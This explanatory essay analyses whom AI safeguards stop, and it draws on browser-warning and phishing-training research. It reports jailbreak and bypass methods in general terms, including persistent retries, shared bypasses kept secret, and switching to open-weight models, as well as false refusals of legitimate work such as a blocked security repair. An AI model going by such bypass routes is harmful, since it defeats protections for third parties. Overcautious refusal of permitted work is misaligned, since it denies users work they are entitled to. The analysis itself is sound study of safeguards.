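# Who AI safeguards stop: refusals, warnings, labels and friction for unskilled and skilled users

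## The safeguards, the users and the question

AI safeguards are measures that companies build into AI products to prevent harm. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude refuse some requests, add warnings or labels to some of their output, and require extra steps before certain actions. Two accounts published a day apart in November 2026 illustrate the usual complaints about safeguards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that its testers got workable attack plans from four popular chatbots after first meeting refusals and other blocks. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards*, a senior product engineer complained that safeguards had stopped Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while it was fixing a security flaw in the engineer's own product.

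A common criticism of safeguards is that they hinder honest users and people who don't know how to get round them, but don't stop anyone who is determined. Whether this is true depends on the safeguard, the kind of skill and the user, and people discussing it can easily misunderstand each other by having different ones in mind.

### Where each safeguard acts

Developers can apply the earliest safeguard before anyone uses a model, by removing dangerous material from the text it learns from so that it never acquires the knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a research review with an advisory panel from 30 countries, suggests that this may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

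A refusal is a decision by a model, or by a filter around it, not to give what the user asked for, even when the model could provide it. Developers train models to refuse by having people rate their answers, then training the models to produce the kind of answer that was rated well. For a plainly dangerous request, that answer is a refusal.

Refusals used to be all or nothing. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the electrical details of setting off a firework, and who may be planning a display or building a bomb. OpenAI's older model o3, trained either to comply or to decline, treated the question as innocent and answered in full. GPT-5 held back the figures, explained why, and pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data. The models responded differently because OpenAI changed what it rewards during training. It now penalizes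 answers that break the safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewards safe answers according to how helpful they are. A refusal that includes an explanation and a safe alternative counts as helpful. Users therefore sometimes get partial answers, and anyone counting refusals has to decide whether to include them.

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests to the main model and the model's answers, and blocks any it scores as dangerous. When a classifier blocks either one in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the product tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

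For requests to do with hacking, Anthropic sorts uses into four bands:

- prohibited use, such as making ransomware;
- high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), which attackers and hired security testers both do;
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning systems that are open to the public;
- benign use, such as fixing simple flaws in code.

The classifiers should block the first two bands and allow benign use. Anthropic also deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, most of them low-risk dual use, and calls this buffer the safety margin. A wider margin blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The engineer's one-line repair looks benign by this list, so the block would be a false refusal, meaning a refusal of a legitimate request.

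A warning puts a caution before or beside an answer without withholding any of it, and it works only if the user reads it and acts on it. The EU's AI Act requires a similar but much milder measure, a notice telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a bulletin from Malta's data protection regulator.

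Content labels act later still, once the output exists, and mostly serve people who come across it afterwards. Some are visible. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has required clear labels on deepfakes (realistic fakes of people or events) and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest. Other labels are embedded in the file for software to detect. The law firm PLMJ describes the kinds that companies can adopt under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. These include signed and time-stamped metadata, which travels with the file, and imperceptible watermarks in the content itself, such as a slight statistical bias in word choice or a faint pattern in the pixels. Since 2 December even systems that were on the EU market before August must mark their output in machine-readable form. Companies that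 fail to do so risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky explained in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). However, Bengio and colleagues report that relatively simple editing can remove, forge or degrade the marks.

Friction is a step that makes an action slower or harder without forbidding it. Some developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, make the user confirm the agent's plan before it proceeds. Friction can also come before the first request, when users have to apply for fuller access. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer verified access to security professionals, who meet fewer automatic refusals once they pass a check, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news article on AI refusals in security work.

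Each of these measures sometimes fails, so developers stack them, an approach they call defence in depth. After a conversation ends, they can still search for patterns of misuse and close accounts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), layering is increasingly common, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

### Bypass skill, domain skill and persistence

Bypassing a safeguard, or "jailbreaking" a model, means getting the model to produce what the safeguard was meant to withhold. Bypass skill is the ability to do that. Domain skill is knowledge and practical ability in the field the request is about, such as biology or hacking. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of bypasses separates the two. One axis measures how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools, with the top score for output that speeds up even experts. Another measures how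 much expertise with language models a person needs to use the bypass. A bypass can be "high on one axis and low on the other".

That second axis also includes persistence, which isn't a skill. In its first outline of the scale, Anthropic gave a low score to a bypass that needs "a great deal of skilled prompting and many retries". Plenty of people have the patience for many retries but aren't skilled at prompting, so persistence should be listed separately.

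A person who posts as Pliny the Liberator may be an example of bypass skill without domain skill. SecurityWeek reported Pliny as saying that elaborate prompting had drawn useful information out of Fable 5 on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Hardly anyone is expert in all four, so Pliny presumably relied on skill with models. Anthropic disputes that the posts show a bypass of Fable 5's safety systems. The blocked engineer is the opposite case. The engineer knew the product, did not get round the block, and finished the repair with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run privately and alter. Switching to another tool in this way, called substitution, gets a person past a refusal without a bypass.

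InternetUA relays a complaint from security professionals that, even after verification, the same request may get a full answer one day, a trimmed answer another day and a refusal on a third. Asking again the next day therefore has a chance of working, and it takes no skill.

Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten tries. If every try had the same independent chance *p* of success, then 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, and *p* would be about 7%. On those assumptions, a safeguard that stops 93 of every 100 tries stops only half of the people who are willing to try ten times. Real tries are not independent, since people learn from their failures and companies suspend accounts. The calculation illustrates how persistence raises the chance of success, but it can't be used to estimate how much persistence would help a beginner.

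### Five groups of users

Users fall into four groups by skill and intent. A skilled user here has bypass skill, domain skill or both, and an unskilled user has little of either. Users in any group may be persistent.

Unskilled legitimate users are presumably the largest group by far. They ask about a lab result or a symptom, and safeguards affect them mainly by mistake. When Fable 5 came out, its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones, and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a revision two months later that reduced the number of questions diverted this way by about 85% in the company's testing.

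Skilled legitimate users, such as virologists and hired security testers, have a harder problem because their requests look like an attacker's. Anthropic writes that whether high-risk security work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. A prompt's wording seldom shows either, and verified access is meant to supply that information.

Unskilled malicious users want to do harm but lack the knowledge or practical ability. A model could give them uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. A refusal takes a lot away from them if the uplift is large, and hardly matters if it is close to zero.

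Skilled malicious users include criminal hackers and state weapons programmes. In its account of the biology safeguards, Anthropic warns that such users know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. It also says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that access to the raw capabilities of such models could speed up state programmes. A refusal may therefore hinder even experts, who might be expected to need a chatbot least.

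Users at risk of harming themselves are a fifth group. They don't fit the grid because the person asking is also the person in danger, and neither "malicious" nor "legitimate" describes them well. In an overview of AI misuse, GAO counts helping users to harm themselves as harmful content, and adds that content may be unintentionally harmful when a system fails to discourage a user's interest in self-harm. By that standard, a bare refusal could fall short, because it withholds the information but does nothing else for the person.

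### Three rival claims

The filter claim is that imperfect barriers still stop most casual harm. Anthropic makes a version of this claim when it says its classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". If the claim is right, most people who meet a refusal while attempting something harmful should give up or settle for a less useful substitute. Unskilled malicious users should do less damage with safeguards than without them, and successful misuse should come disproportionately from skilled or unusually patient people. The claim fails if refused users mostly find an equally good substitute, or if the model could not have helped them more than a web search would.

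The burden claim is that safeguards hinder honest and unskilled users while determined ones get past them. As techtipsy puts it, "Bad actors reach their goals with or without your 'safe' models." Some professional defenders make a similar complaint. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models hamper security teams responding to an attack, while their adversaries work without constraints.

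This claim contains two predictions. The first is that false refusals are common and affect people doing legitimate work. The second is that safeguards barely change how often determined attackers get what they want or how much effort it takes. Effort matters as well as the success rate, because an attacker who gets through after three weeks instead of three minutes has still lost time. Anthropic concedes much of the first prediction in its announcements about Fable 5, and the filter claim is compatible with it. The two claims conflict on the second prediction and on how many malicious users are determined.

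The false-assurance claim is that safeguards make people trust whatever is not blocked or labelled. The law firm Slaughter and May considers who would be liable if a bad actor stripped the marks from a deepfake and spread it unlabelled. A viewer used to labels might also mistake the unlabelled deepfake for a real photograph. An experiment can test the claim by showing one group labels on some AI images and another group no labels. If the claim is right, the first group should believe the unlabelled fakes more. Likewise, people should trust a chatbot's answer without a warning more when its other answers carry warnings.

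A related worry is that when safeguards are hidden, users can't be sure whether an answer is the model's best or has been held back. Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on its help with developing advanced language models. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, Fortune (2026) reported.

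## When a barrier that can be bypassed still reduces harm: theory and a worked example

A safeguard can stop most malicious users and still prevent little harm if the few who get past it are the most able to do damage. It can also prevent a lot of harm even when most skilled attackers get past it, if beginners would have caused most of the harm. A short formula helps tell these cases apart.

### The model

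Divide malicious users into groups by skill. For each group, the harm that a safeguard prevents is

N × b × p × (1 − 1/u) × H

and the total is the sum over the groups. N is the number of malicious users in the group, and b is the share of them that the safeguard stops. The chance that one of them causes harm with the AI's help is p, and H is the amount of harm if that happens.

The term in brackets accounts for substitution, where a refused user turns to their next best source. If AI makes a person u times as likely to succeed as that source would, a refusal lowers their chance of success from p to p/u. A refusal prevents nothing when u is 1, because the AI adds nothing, and it halves the chance when u is 2. When u is very large, a refused user has almost no chance of success.

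The harm the safeguard does to legitimate users is L × f × c, where L is the number of legitimate users, f is the share who meet a false refusal, and c is the average harm from each false refusal. By this measure, the safeguard is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate similar quantities in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a success does. They do this first for attackers who use little or no AI, then for attackers who use it. The difference is the harm that AI adds, which is the most a refusal could remove.

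### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A million people use a chatbot, and 1,000 of them are malicious: 900 unskilled and 100 skilled. The safeguard stops 80% of the unskilled group and 10% of the skilled group. With the AI's help, an unskilled user has a 0.1% chance of causing an incident and a skilled user has a 5% chance. All incidents are equally harmful, and refused users have no other source of help, so the term in brackets equals 1.

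| | Unskilled | Skilled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Stopped by the safeguard | 720 | 10 | 730 |
| Still getting help | 180 | 90 | 270 |
| Expected incidents without the safeguard | 0.9 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Expected incidents with the safeguard | 0.18 | 4.5 | 4.68 |

The safeguard cuts the number of malicious users who get help by 73% but expected incidents by only 21%, because it hardly affects the skilled group, which would have caused 85% of the incidents without it. If it wrongly refuses 2% of the 999,000 legitimate users once each, there are 19,980 false refusals, or about 16,400 for each incident prevented. The rate can be far higher than 2% in a single subject, as it was when Fable 5's classifiers diverted almost all biology questions.

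In this example, the safeguard stops nearly three quarters of malicious users, but almost four fifths of the harm still happens. Raising the share of skilled users stopped from 10% to 25% would prevent another 0.75 incidents, slightly more than the safeguard now prevents by stopping 720 unskilled users.

### Who would have caused the harm

Assuming that refused users have no other source makes the safeguard look more effective. If u is 2 for everyone, the cut in expected incidents shrinks from 21% to 10%. For some tasks u may be close to 1, because the next best source can be another AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can remove many biological safeguards from open-weight models. Only trials can measure u.

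Assuming that unskilled users almost never succeed lowers the safeguard's estimated benefit. Suppose a more capable model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% and nothing else in the example changes. The safeguard then reduces expected incidents from 9.5 to 5.4, or by 43%. This is twice the percentage reduction in the original example, because a larger share of the expected incidents now comes from people the safeguard can stop.

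*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sorts cyberattackers into five tiers, from low-skill, high-volume criminals up to states. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion of cybercrime harm a year, and that the two lowest tiers would cause 73% of it. Attacks from these tiers each do relatively little damage, but there are tens of millions of them. A safeguard that stopped 80% of those two tiers and 10% of the others, as in the worked example, would remove 61% of the added harm.

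That result depends on the split between tiers, which is weakly supported. Anterola and colleagues chose the values for each tier so that they would add up to an outside estimate of global cybercrime, and they call the dominance of the low tiers a modelling choice. They also assume that ordinary safety filters remove 40% of the lowest tier's exposure and 55% of the highest tier's. They have no measurements to support this assumption, which reverses the usual expectation that skill helps people get past filters.

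*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports tentative results from models of nine attack scenarios. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of them, but neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently benefited more. We may therefore need to ask separately for each crime who would have caused the harm.

### Barriers that cost time

The formula treats people as either stopped or not stopped. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which has several co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, instead treats a safeguard as something that delays people. Its model covers novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

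Experts estimate how long novices would be willing to spend on an attempt and how their chance of success grows with time spent. Hired testers then try to get the AI to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take to get round the safeguards. The developer adds that time to the novice's schedule to estimate the chance of success with safeguards in place.

Suppose a plan needs 100 answers and a novice could work through ten a day with an unprotected model, finishing in ten days. If getting round the safeguards adds 50 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success on day 60, but many people would have given up by then. A barrier that everyone could eventually get past therefore still prevents harm if enough people give up first. In the formula, b becomes the share who give up.

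Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also assumes that novices keep making the same requests in the same order, but a real person might switch to another tool after the first week. The model suits long projects, because when a few answers are enough to do serious harm, the delay is short and the argument is hard to make.

### When one person's bypass serves everyone

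The worked example has so far assumed that users don't share bypasses. If a skilled user publishes one and half of the 720 blocked unskilled users adopt it, expected incidents rise from 4.68 to 5.04, and the safeguard's reduction in incidents falls from 21% to 15%. The number of false refusals doesn't change, so there are now about 23,200 for each incident prevented. If half of the ten blocked skilled users also adopt the bypass, the reduction falls to 10%.

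A skilled user who shares a way around a safeguard can help less skilled users get past it too. The proportion of beginners the safeguard stops then depends less on their own ability than on how far the bypass spreads, how easy it is to use and how long it keeps working.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied how quickly defences lose effectiveness, using reusable bypasses that people posted during 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of bypass attempts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When they instead retrained the detector every week on its own earlier classifications, it missed only 0.3% and wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand. The test was fairly easy because Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers were not designing their prompts to evade the detector.

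Developers have to find a bypass before they can block it, which gives its users a reason to keep it secret. *Do Anything Now* (2023) describes groups that asked members not to post their bypasses publicly, to avoid detection. Secrecy makes a bypass last longer but keeps it from most beginners. The bypasses that help the largest number of unskilled people are also the easiest for developers to find.

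Clymer and colleagues simulated a case in which a shared bypass suddenly defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, because novices still needed a long time to finish their projects. A developer who responded within a month would have been in time. However, they assumed that news of the bypass wouldn't prompt anyone new to try.

### Layers that fail together

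Layering safeguards, known as defence in depth, helps only if a method that bypasses one can still fail against another. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* compares the approach to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections substantially although none is fully effective alone.

If each layer misses some share of attacks and the layers fail independently, the share that gets through all of them is the product of the miss rates, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this result depends on independence. The paper is about techniques for keeping AI systems themselves from causing harm, but the arithmetic is the same. If ten layers each fail 10% of the time and are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times.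 If they always fail on the same occasions, all ten fail together one time in ten, so nine of them add no protection.

Real layers probably fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to do the same job. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Nogueira and colleagues found the same pattern in code written by twelve AI models. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. A chatbot and a classifier that learned from similar text may likewise miss the same disguised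 request, though we can't tell how often from the coding experiments.

Differences in users' skill also make layers fail together. If the worked example had a second layer, identical to the first, and the two failed independently within each group, 4% of the unskilled and 81% of the skilled would get past both, a total of 117 people. A prediction based only on each layer's overall pass rate of 27% for malicious users would be 73. The second layer would increase the reduction in expected incidents from 21% to 31%, but it would also nearly double false refusals, to about 39,600.

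A second layer that stopped only half of the skilled users and half of the unskilled users would work much better than the duplicate. With that layer instead, expected incidents fall by 60%.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA might be a layer of this kind, since being good at prompting a chatbot doesn't help anyone get an order past the supplier. In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that it fell back close to 0.3% when the experts assumed measures that included both mandatory screening and AI safeguards. These are opinions about an event with almost no precedent, so they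 are better evidence of what experts expect than of how well the layers would work.

### What a false refusal may cost

Each prevented incident in the original example comes with about 16,400 false refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those refusals do. Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, considered the same question for computer security advice in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. He argued that people who ignored warnings and chose weak passwords were acting rationally, though experts often blamed laziness. If a piece of advice lowers the chance of becoming a victim by Δp, it is worth Δp × H to the average user. The advice does more harm than good if the time and effort of following it are worth more than that.

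One of Herley's examples was phishing, in which fake sites steal people's passwords. About 0.37% of users fell for it each year. If each victim spent ten hours recovering, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year. Spending one minute a day checking web addresses would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long as the average user lost to phishing.

Herley also found no evidence that certificate warnings, which browsers show when they can't confirm a site's identity, had ever saved a user from harm. Phishing sites at the time mostly didn't use certificates, so they didn't set off the warning, while legitimate sites with expired or faulty certificates regularly did. But if fraudsters avoided certificates because of the warnings, the warnings had a deterrent effect that a count of false alarms leaves out. Counts of refusals also leave out people who never ask because they expect a refusal.

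Herley valued users' time at twice the US minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. At that rate, a false refusal that wastes five minutes costs about $1.20, and the safeguard in the worked example saves more than it costs if the average incident does more than about $20,000 of harm. Anterola and colleagues put the harm at $10,000 for a successful account takeover and $250,000 for a successful business email fraud. On those figures, the safeguard would cost more than it saved against account takeovers but save much more than it cost against email fraud.

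A few expensive refusals can change whether the safeguard is justified. If one refusal in a hundred delayed an urgent security repair and cost $1,000, the average cost per refusal would rise to about $11. The average incident would then have to do about $180,000 of harm to justify the safeguard.

Herley's case against security advice applies only partly to AI. Security advice mostly protects the person who follows it, who can judge whether it is worth the trouble. Many refusals protect strangers, so a user may judge the inconvenience correctly without knowing anything about the benefit. Herley also warns against judging advice by the worst case, because the average harm is far smaller, but for a rare catastrophe even the average can be large. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the experts' forecasts amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year, and preventing them would justify taking up a great deal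 of users' time.

One of Herley's remedies, aiming the burden at the people most at risk instead of at everyone, does carry over. Verified access does something similar by sparing professionals the refusals that hinder them most. It reduces the burden in the model without letting more malicious users through, provided that the identity checks work.

### Protecting people from their own mistakes

A safeguard meant to stop users from harming themselves burdens the same people it protects. *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) developed a test for such rules, called "asymmetric paternalism". A good rule greatly helps people who are making a mistake and barely burdens people who aren't. Defaults that anyone can override are a typical example. By this test, being able to bypass a barrier is an advantage, because people who know what they want lose very little.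 A warning or a short pause before an answer fits the test well, but a refusal fits only if people who are wrongly refused lose little.

The argument doesn't apply to malicious users. Someone planning a fraud isn't making a mistake that a reminder would correct, and the easy bypass that protects a careful user's freedom also lets the attacker through. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, the legal scholar Sunstein, who defends the gentle measures known as nudges, accepts that they are not enough when people's choices harm others.

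Even for self-harm, the argument works only if most people who bypass a barrier didn't need it. Skill at bypassing a barrier is a poor guide to whether someone needs it. A programmer in a crisis might get past a warning in seconds, while a nurse with a routine question about overdoses might give up.

Sunstein thinks that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons, but that very strong evidence could justify bans for people's own protection. Critics worry about how far this goes. *About this Issue*, which introduces a debate in the libertarian Cato Institute's online journal Cato Unbound, describes the new paternalists' proposals as ranging "from mild to downright intrusive". Moving from a nudge to a ban is comparable to a chatbot moving from a warning to a refusal. The case for refusing depends on how many people in danger would ignore a warning but give up when refused, and on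 what happens to them next.

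## Studies of computer security warnings

Web browsers were showing warnings that users could click through long before ChatGPT existed. A warning appears when the browser detects signs that a site is fake or carries malicious software, or when it can't verify the site's identity. Researchers have measured how often people click through, in laboratories and in millions of real cases. Their results show how much a barrier that anyone can get past changes what people do, and whether skilled users respond to it differently.

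### Laboratory studies

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, tested phishing warnings on 60 people who thought they were in a study of online shopping. Participants used their own credit cards to buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from a shop on eBay. After each purchase, the experimenters sent an email that appeared to come from the retailer and linked to a fake login page. All but two participants followed at least one of the links.

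Firefox dimmed the fake page and put a warning over it, and none of its 20 users entered their details. Internet Explorer had two warnings. One filled the screen, and 9 of the 20 people in that group still entered their details. The other was a small box that offered no advice, and 9 of the 10 people in that group entered their details, the same number as in a control group of 10 who saw no warning. The small box could take five seconds to appear, and anyone already typing by then dismissed it by accident.

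Two people closed the full-screen warning without reading it, went back to the email and tried the link again four or five times. They gave up because they thought the site was broken, so the warning protected them even though they had learned nothing from it.

People ignored certificate warnings, which concern a site's identity, much more often. In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues had 100 people look up information on websites that triggered these warnings. On a bank's site, 90% of Internet Explorer 7 and Firefox 2 users clicked through the warning, compared with 55% of Firefox 3 users. On a university library's site, the figures were five to ten percentage points higher. Some participants found the Firefox 3 warning so complicated that they asked to switch browsers.

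Laboratory studies may overstate how often people ignore warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a repeat of the experiment in which 80% of the people using a later version of Firefox clicked through the warning on the bank's site. More than 40% of the participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

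### Warnings in everyday use

Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by recording how people responded to 25.4 million real warnings in Chrome and Firefox in the spring and early summer of 2013. The data came from users who shared usage statistics with the browser makers. Firefox users clicked through 7% of malware warnings, 9% of phishing warnings and 33% of certificate warnings. The figures for Chrome were 23%, 18% and 70%. People heeded most warnings of every kind except Chrome's certificate warning. Browser makers had redesigned their warnings since the laboratory studies, which probably explains some of the improvement.

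Extra clicks didn't seem to deter people much. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed them more often. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide when they see the warning and that further clicks rarely change the decision. The two browsers had different users and different warnings, though, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of an extra click.

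*Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment from the summer of 2014 on how to make Chrome's certificate warning work better. For a month, users of Chrome's test releases saw different versions of the warning. With the old warning, 31% of people turned back. Simpler wording in the old layout raised this only to 32%, but the same wording in a new layout raised it to 58%. The new layout made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the option to proceed behind a link marked "Advanced". Separately, the paper estimates that hidden steps of this kind improve adherence by 2% to 15%, depending on how complicated the steps are.

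Google then gave the new warning to everyone. Among ordinary users who shared statistics, the proportion who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't explain much of the change.

Felt and colleagues mainly hoped to help people understand the warning, but they failed. They asked people whether ignoring it while checking their email might result in malware on the computer or a hacker reading the email. The share who correctly chose the hacker was 38% with the old wording and 49% with the new, which is no better than guessing. A warning can evidently protect people who don't understand the danger, which matters for unskilled users. But Felt and colleagues couldn't tell real attacks from false alarms, so some of the extra people who turned back may have had no reason to. They also couldn't count the people who opened the same page in another browser.

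### Do skilled users ignore warnings more?

Akhawe and Felt had no direct measure of skill, so they treated two things as rough signs of it. One was using the Linux operating system, and the other was using "nightly" test versions of a browser, which change every day and are intended for advanced users. The table shows the percentage of warnings each group clicked through.

| Warning | Windows | Linux | Standard version | Nightly version |
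|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox malware | 7.1 | 18.2 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Firefox phishing | 8.9 | 34.8 | 9.1 | 25.9 |
| Firefox certificate | 32.5 | 58.7 | 32.2 (beta) | 43.0 |
| Chrome malware | 23.5 | 13.9 | 23.2 | 54.8 |
| Chrome phishing | 17.9 | 31.0 | 18.0 | 20.4 |
| Chrome certificate | 71.1 | 64.2 | 70.2 | 74.0 |

Linux users clicked through four of the six kinds of warning more often than Windows users did, and the other two less often. The result for one of the four, the Firefox certificate warning, comes from a Linux sample of only 58. Nightly users ignored Chrome's malware warning more than twice as often as users of the standard version, but nightly and standard users ignored Firefox's malware warning at almost the same rate.

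Expertise could justify some of the extra clicks. Linux attracts less malware, so Linux users take less of a risk by visiting an infected site. But Linux gives no extra protection against phishing, and Linux users ignored Firefox's phishing warning about four times as often as Windows users did. They can't have been spotting false alarms, because nearly all phishing warnings were correct. They may have been overconfident, or skilled users may have opened the pages out of curiosity, knowing better than to type in a password. Akhawe and Felt leave the cause open, and they didn't measure whether anyone's password was stolen. They also didn't check whether people who use Linux or nightly versions are more skilled.

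Egelman and colleagues came closer to measuring skill by asking participants whether they had ever designed a website, registered a domain name, configured a firewall or used SSH, a tool for logging in to other computers. Among Internet Explorer users, those with more of this experience tended to ignore the warnings more. Experience made no difference among Firefox users, because they all obeyed the warnings. But people who could explain what phishing was were more likely to read and heed the warnings. General technical experience may therefore make people bolder, while knowing about the particular danger may make them more careful. In a small interview study that Akhawe and Felt cite, advanced users said they would not click through a certificate warning on a bank's site, but novices said they would.

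Even the groups that ignored warnings more often usually heeded those about malware and phishing. The only exception in the table is nightly users who saw Chrome's malware warning. All of these people presumably knew how to click through, so most of them chose to turn back. People who can bypass a barrier may still choose not to when it is there for their own benefit.

### Habituation and false alarms

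Habituation means responding less to something as it is repeated. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) wrote in *From Warning to Wallpaper* that earlier research on security warnings had only inferred habituation or measured it indirectly. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues later scanned the brains of 15 people for about half an hour a day from Monday to Friday. Each day, participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. As the warnings were repeated, activity fell in the parts of the brain that process images, and people's eyes rested on fewer points. The response partly recovered after a day's break. It faded more slowly for the half of the warnings that changed colour, symbol or movement from one showing to the next.

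Vance and colleagues then tested whether people's behaviour changed too. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three Android apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, a screen listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app whose list included one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and the students had passed a quiz on these permissions. At first they rejected 87% of these apps. By the end, students who always saw the same screen design rejected 55%, and students who saw changing designs rejected 76%. The students saw fewer than five permission screens a day on average.

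Learning may explain some of this decline. The apps were safe, so students who accepted a forbidden permission lost no photos or money and may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. Learning can't easily explain the 21-point gap between the groups, though, because the apps were equally harmless for both.

False alarms give people both a reason to ignore a warning and more practice at ignoring it. An earlier study cited by Akhawe and Felt found that a fifth of the thousand most popular encrypted sites set off false certificate warnings. In Chrome, the most common certificate error made up 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through it 82% of the time. Warnings about expired certificates made up 18%, and users clicked through 57% of those. About half of the clicks on the most common error came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. This fits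 Herley's argument that ignoring such warnings can be rational, but we would also expect it from habituation alone.

False alarms from one kind of warning can also lead people to ignore another. Internet Explorer's full-screen phishing warning looked much like its certificate warning, and half of the people who saw it in the shopping experiment said they had seen it before. "Oh, I always ignore those," one participant said. In Firefox, whose phishing warning looked different, only a fifth said they recognised it. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, found that habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings, possibly even when people can consciously tell them apart. Making the warnings look different from the notifications, or require a different response, reduced this effect.

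A chatbot that attaches the same caution to every medical answer would probably have this problem too. Its most frequent users would be the least likely to notice the caution when it mattered, because they would have seen it so often.

### Training people to spot the danger

Organisations also try to teach people to recognise danger without a warning. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested such training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Over eight months, it sent them simulated phishing emails about once a month, using ten different messages. Employees in the training groups who clicked the link in a message saw a page explaining their mistake and how to avoid it, while those in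 the control group saw an ordinary error page.

Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The wording of the email mattered far more, since 1% or 2% of recipients fell for some messages and more than 30% fell for others. Employees who had recently finished the hospital's annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

Most employees got little training. In a typical month, only about 10% clicked on a simulated phishing email, and only those who clicked saw a training page. More than half of visits to these pages ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the material. People who completed the interactive versions were 19% less likely to click on a later simulated phishing email, but they may already have been more careful.

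Over 56% of the employees clicked at least once during the study, and avoiding one message was a poor predictor of avoiding the next. How easily a person is fooled can vary from one email to another, so "unskilled" may describe a situation as much as a user.

Ho and colleagues describe another trial, by Lain and colleagues, with 14,000 employees over 15 months, in which trained staff did worse than untrained staff. In a smaller follow-up, training helped a little, but no more than an email warning people of the consequences of failing again, so the benefit may have come mostly from the reminder.

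### Permission prompts in AI agents

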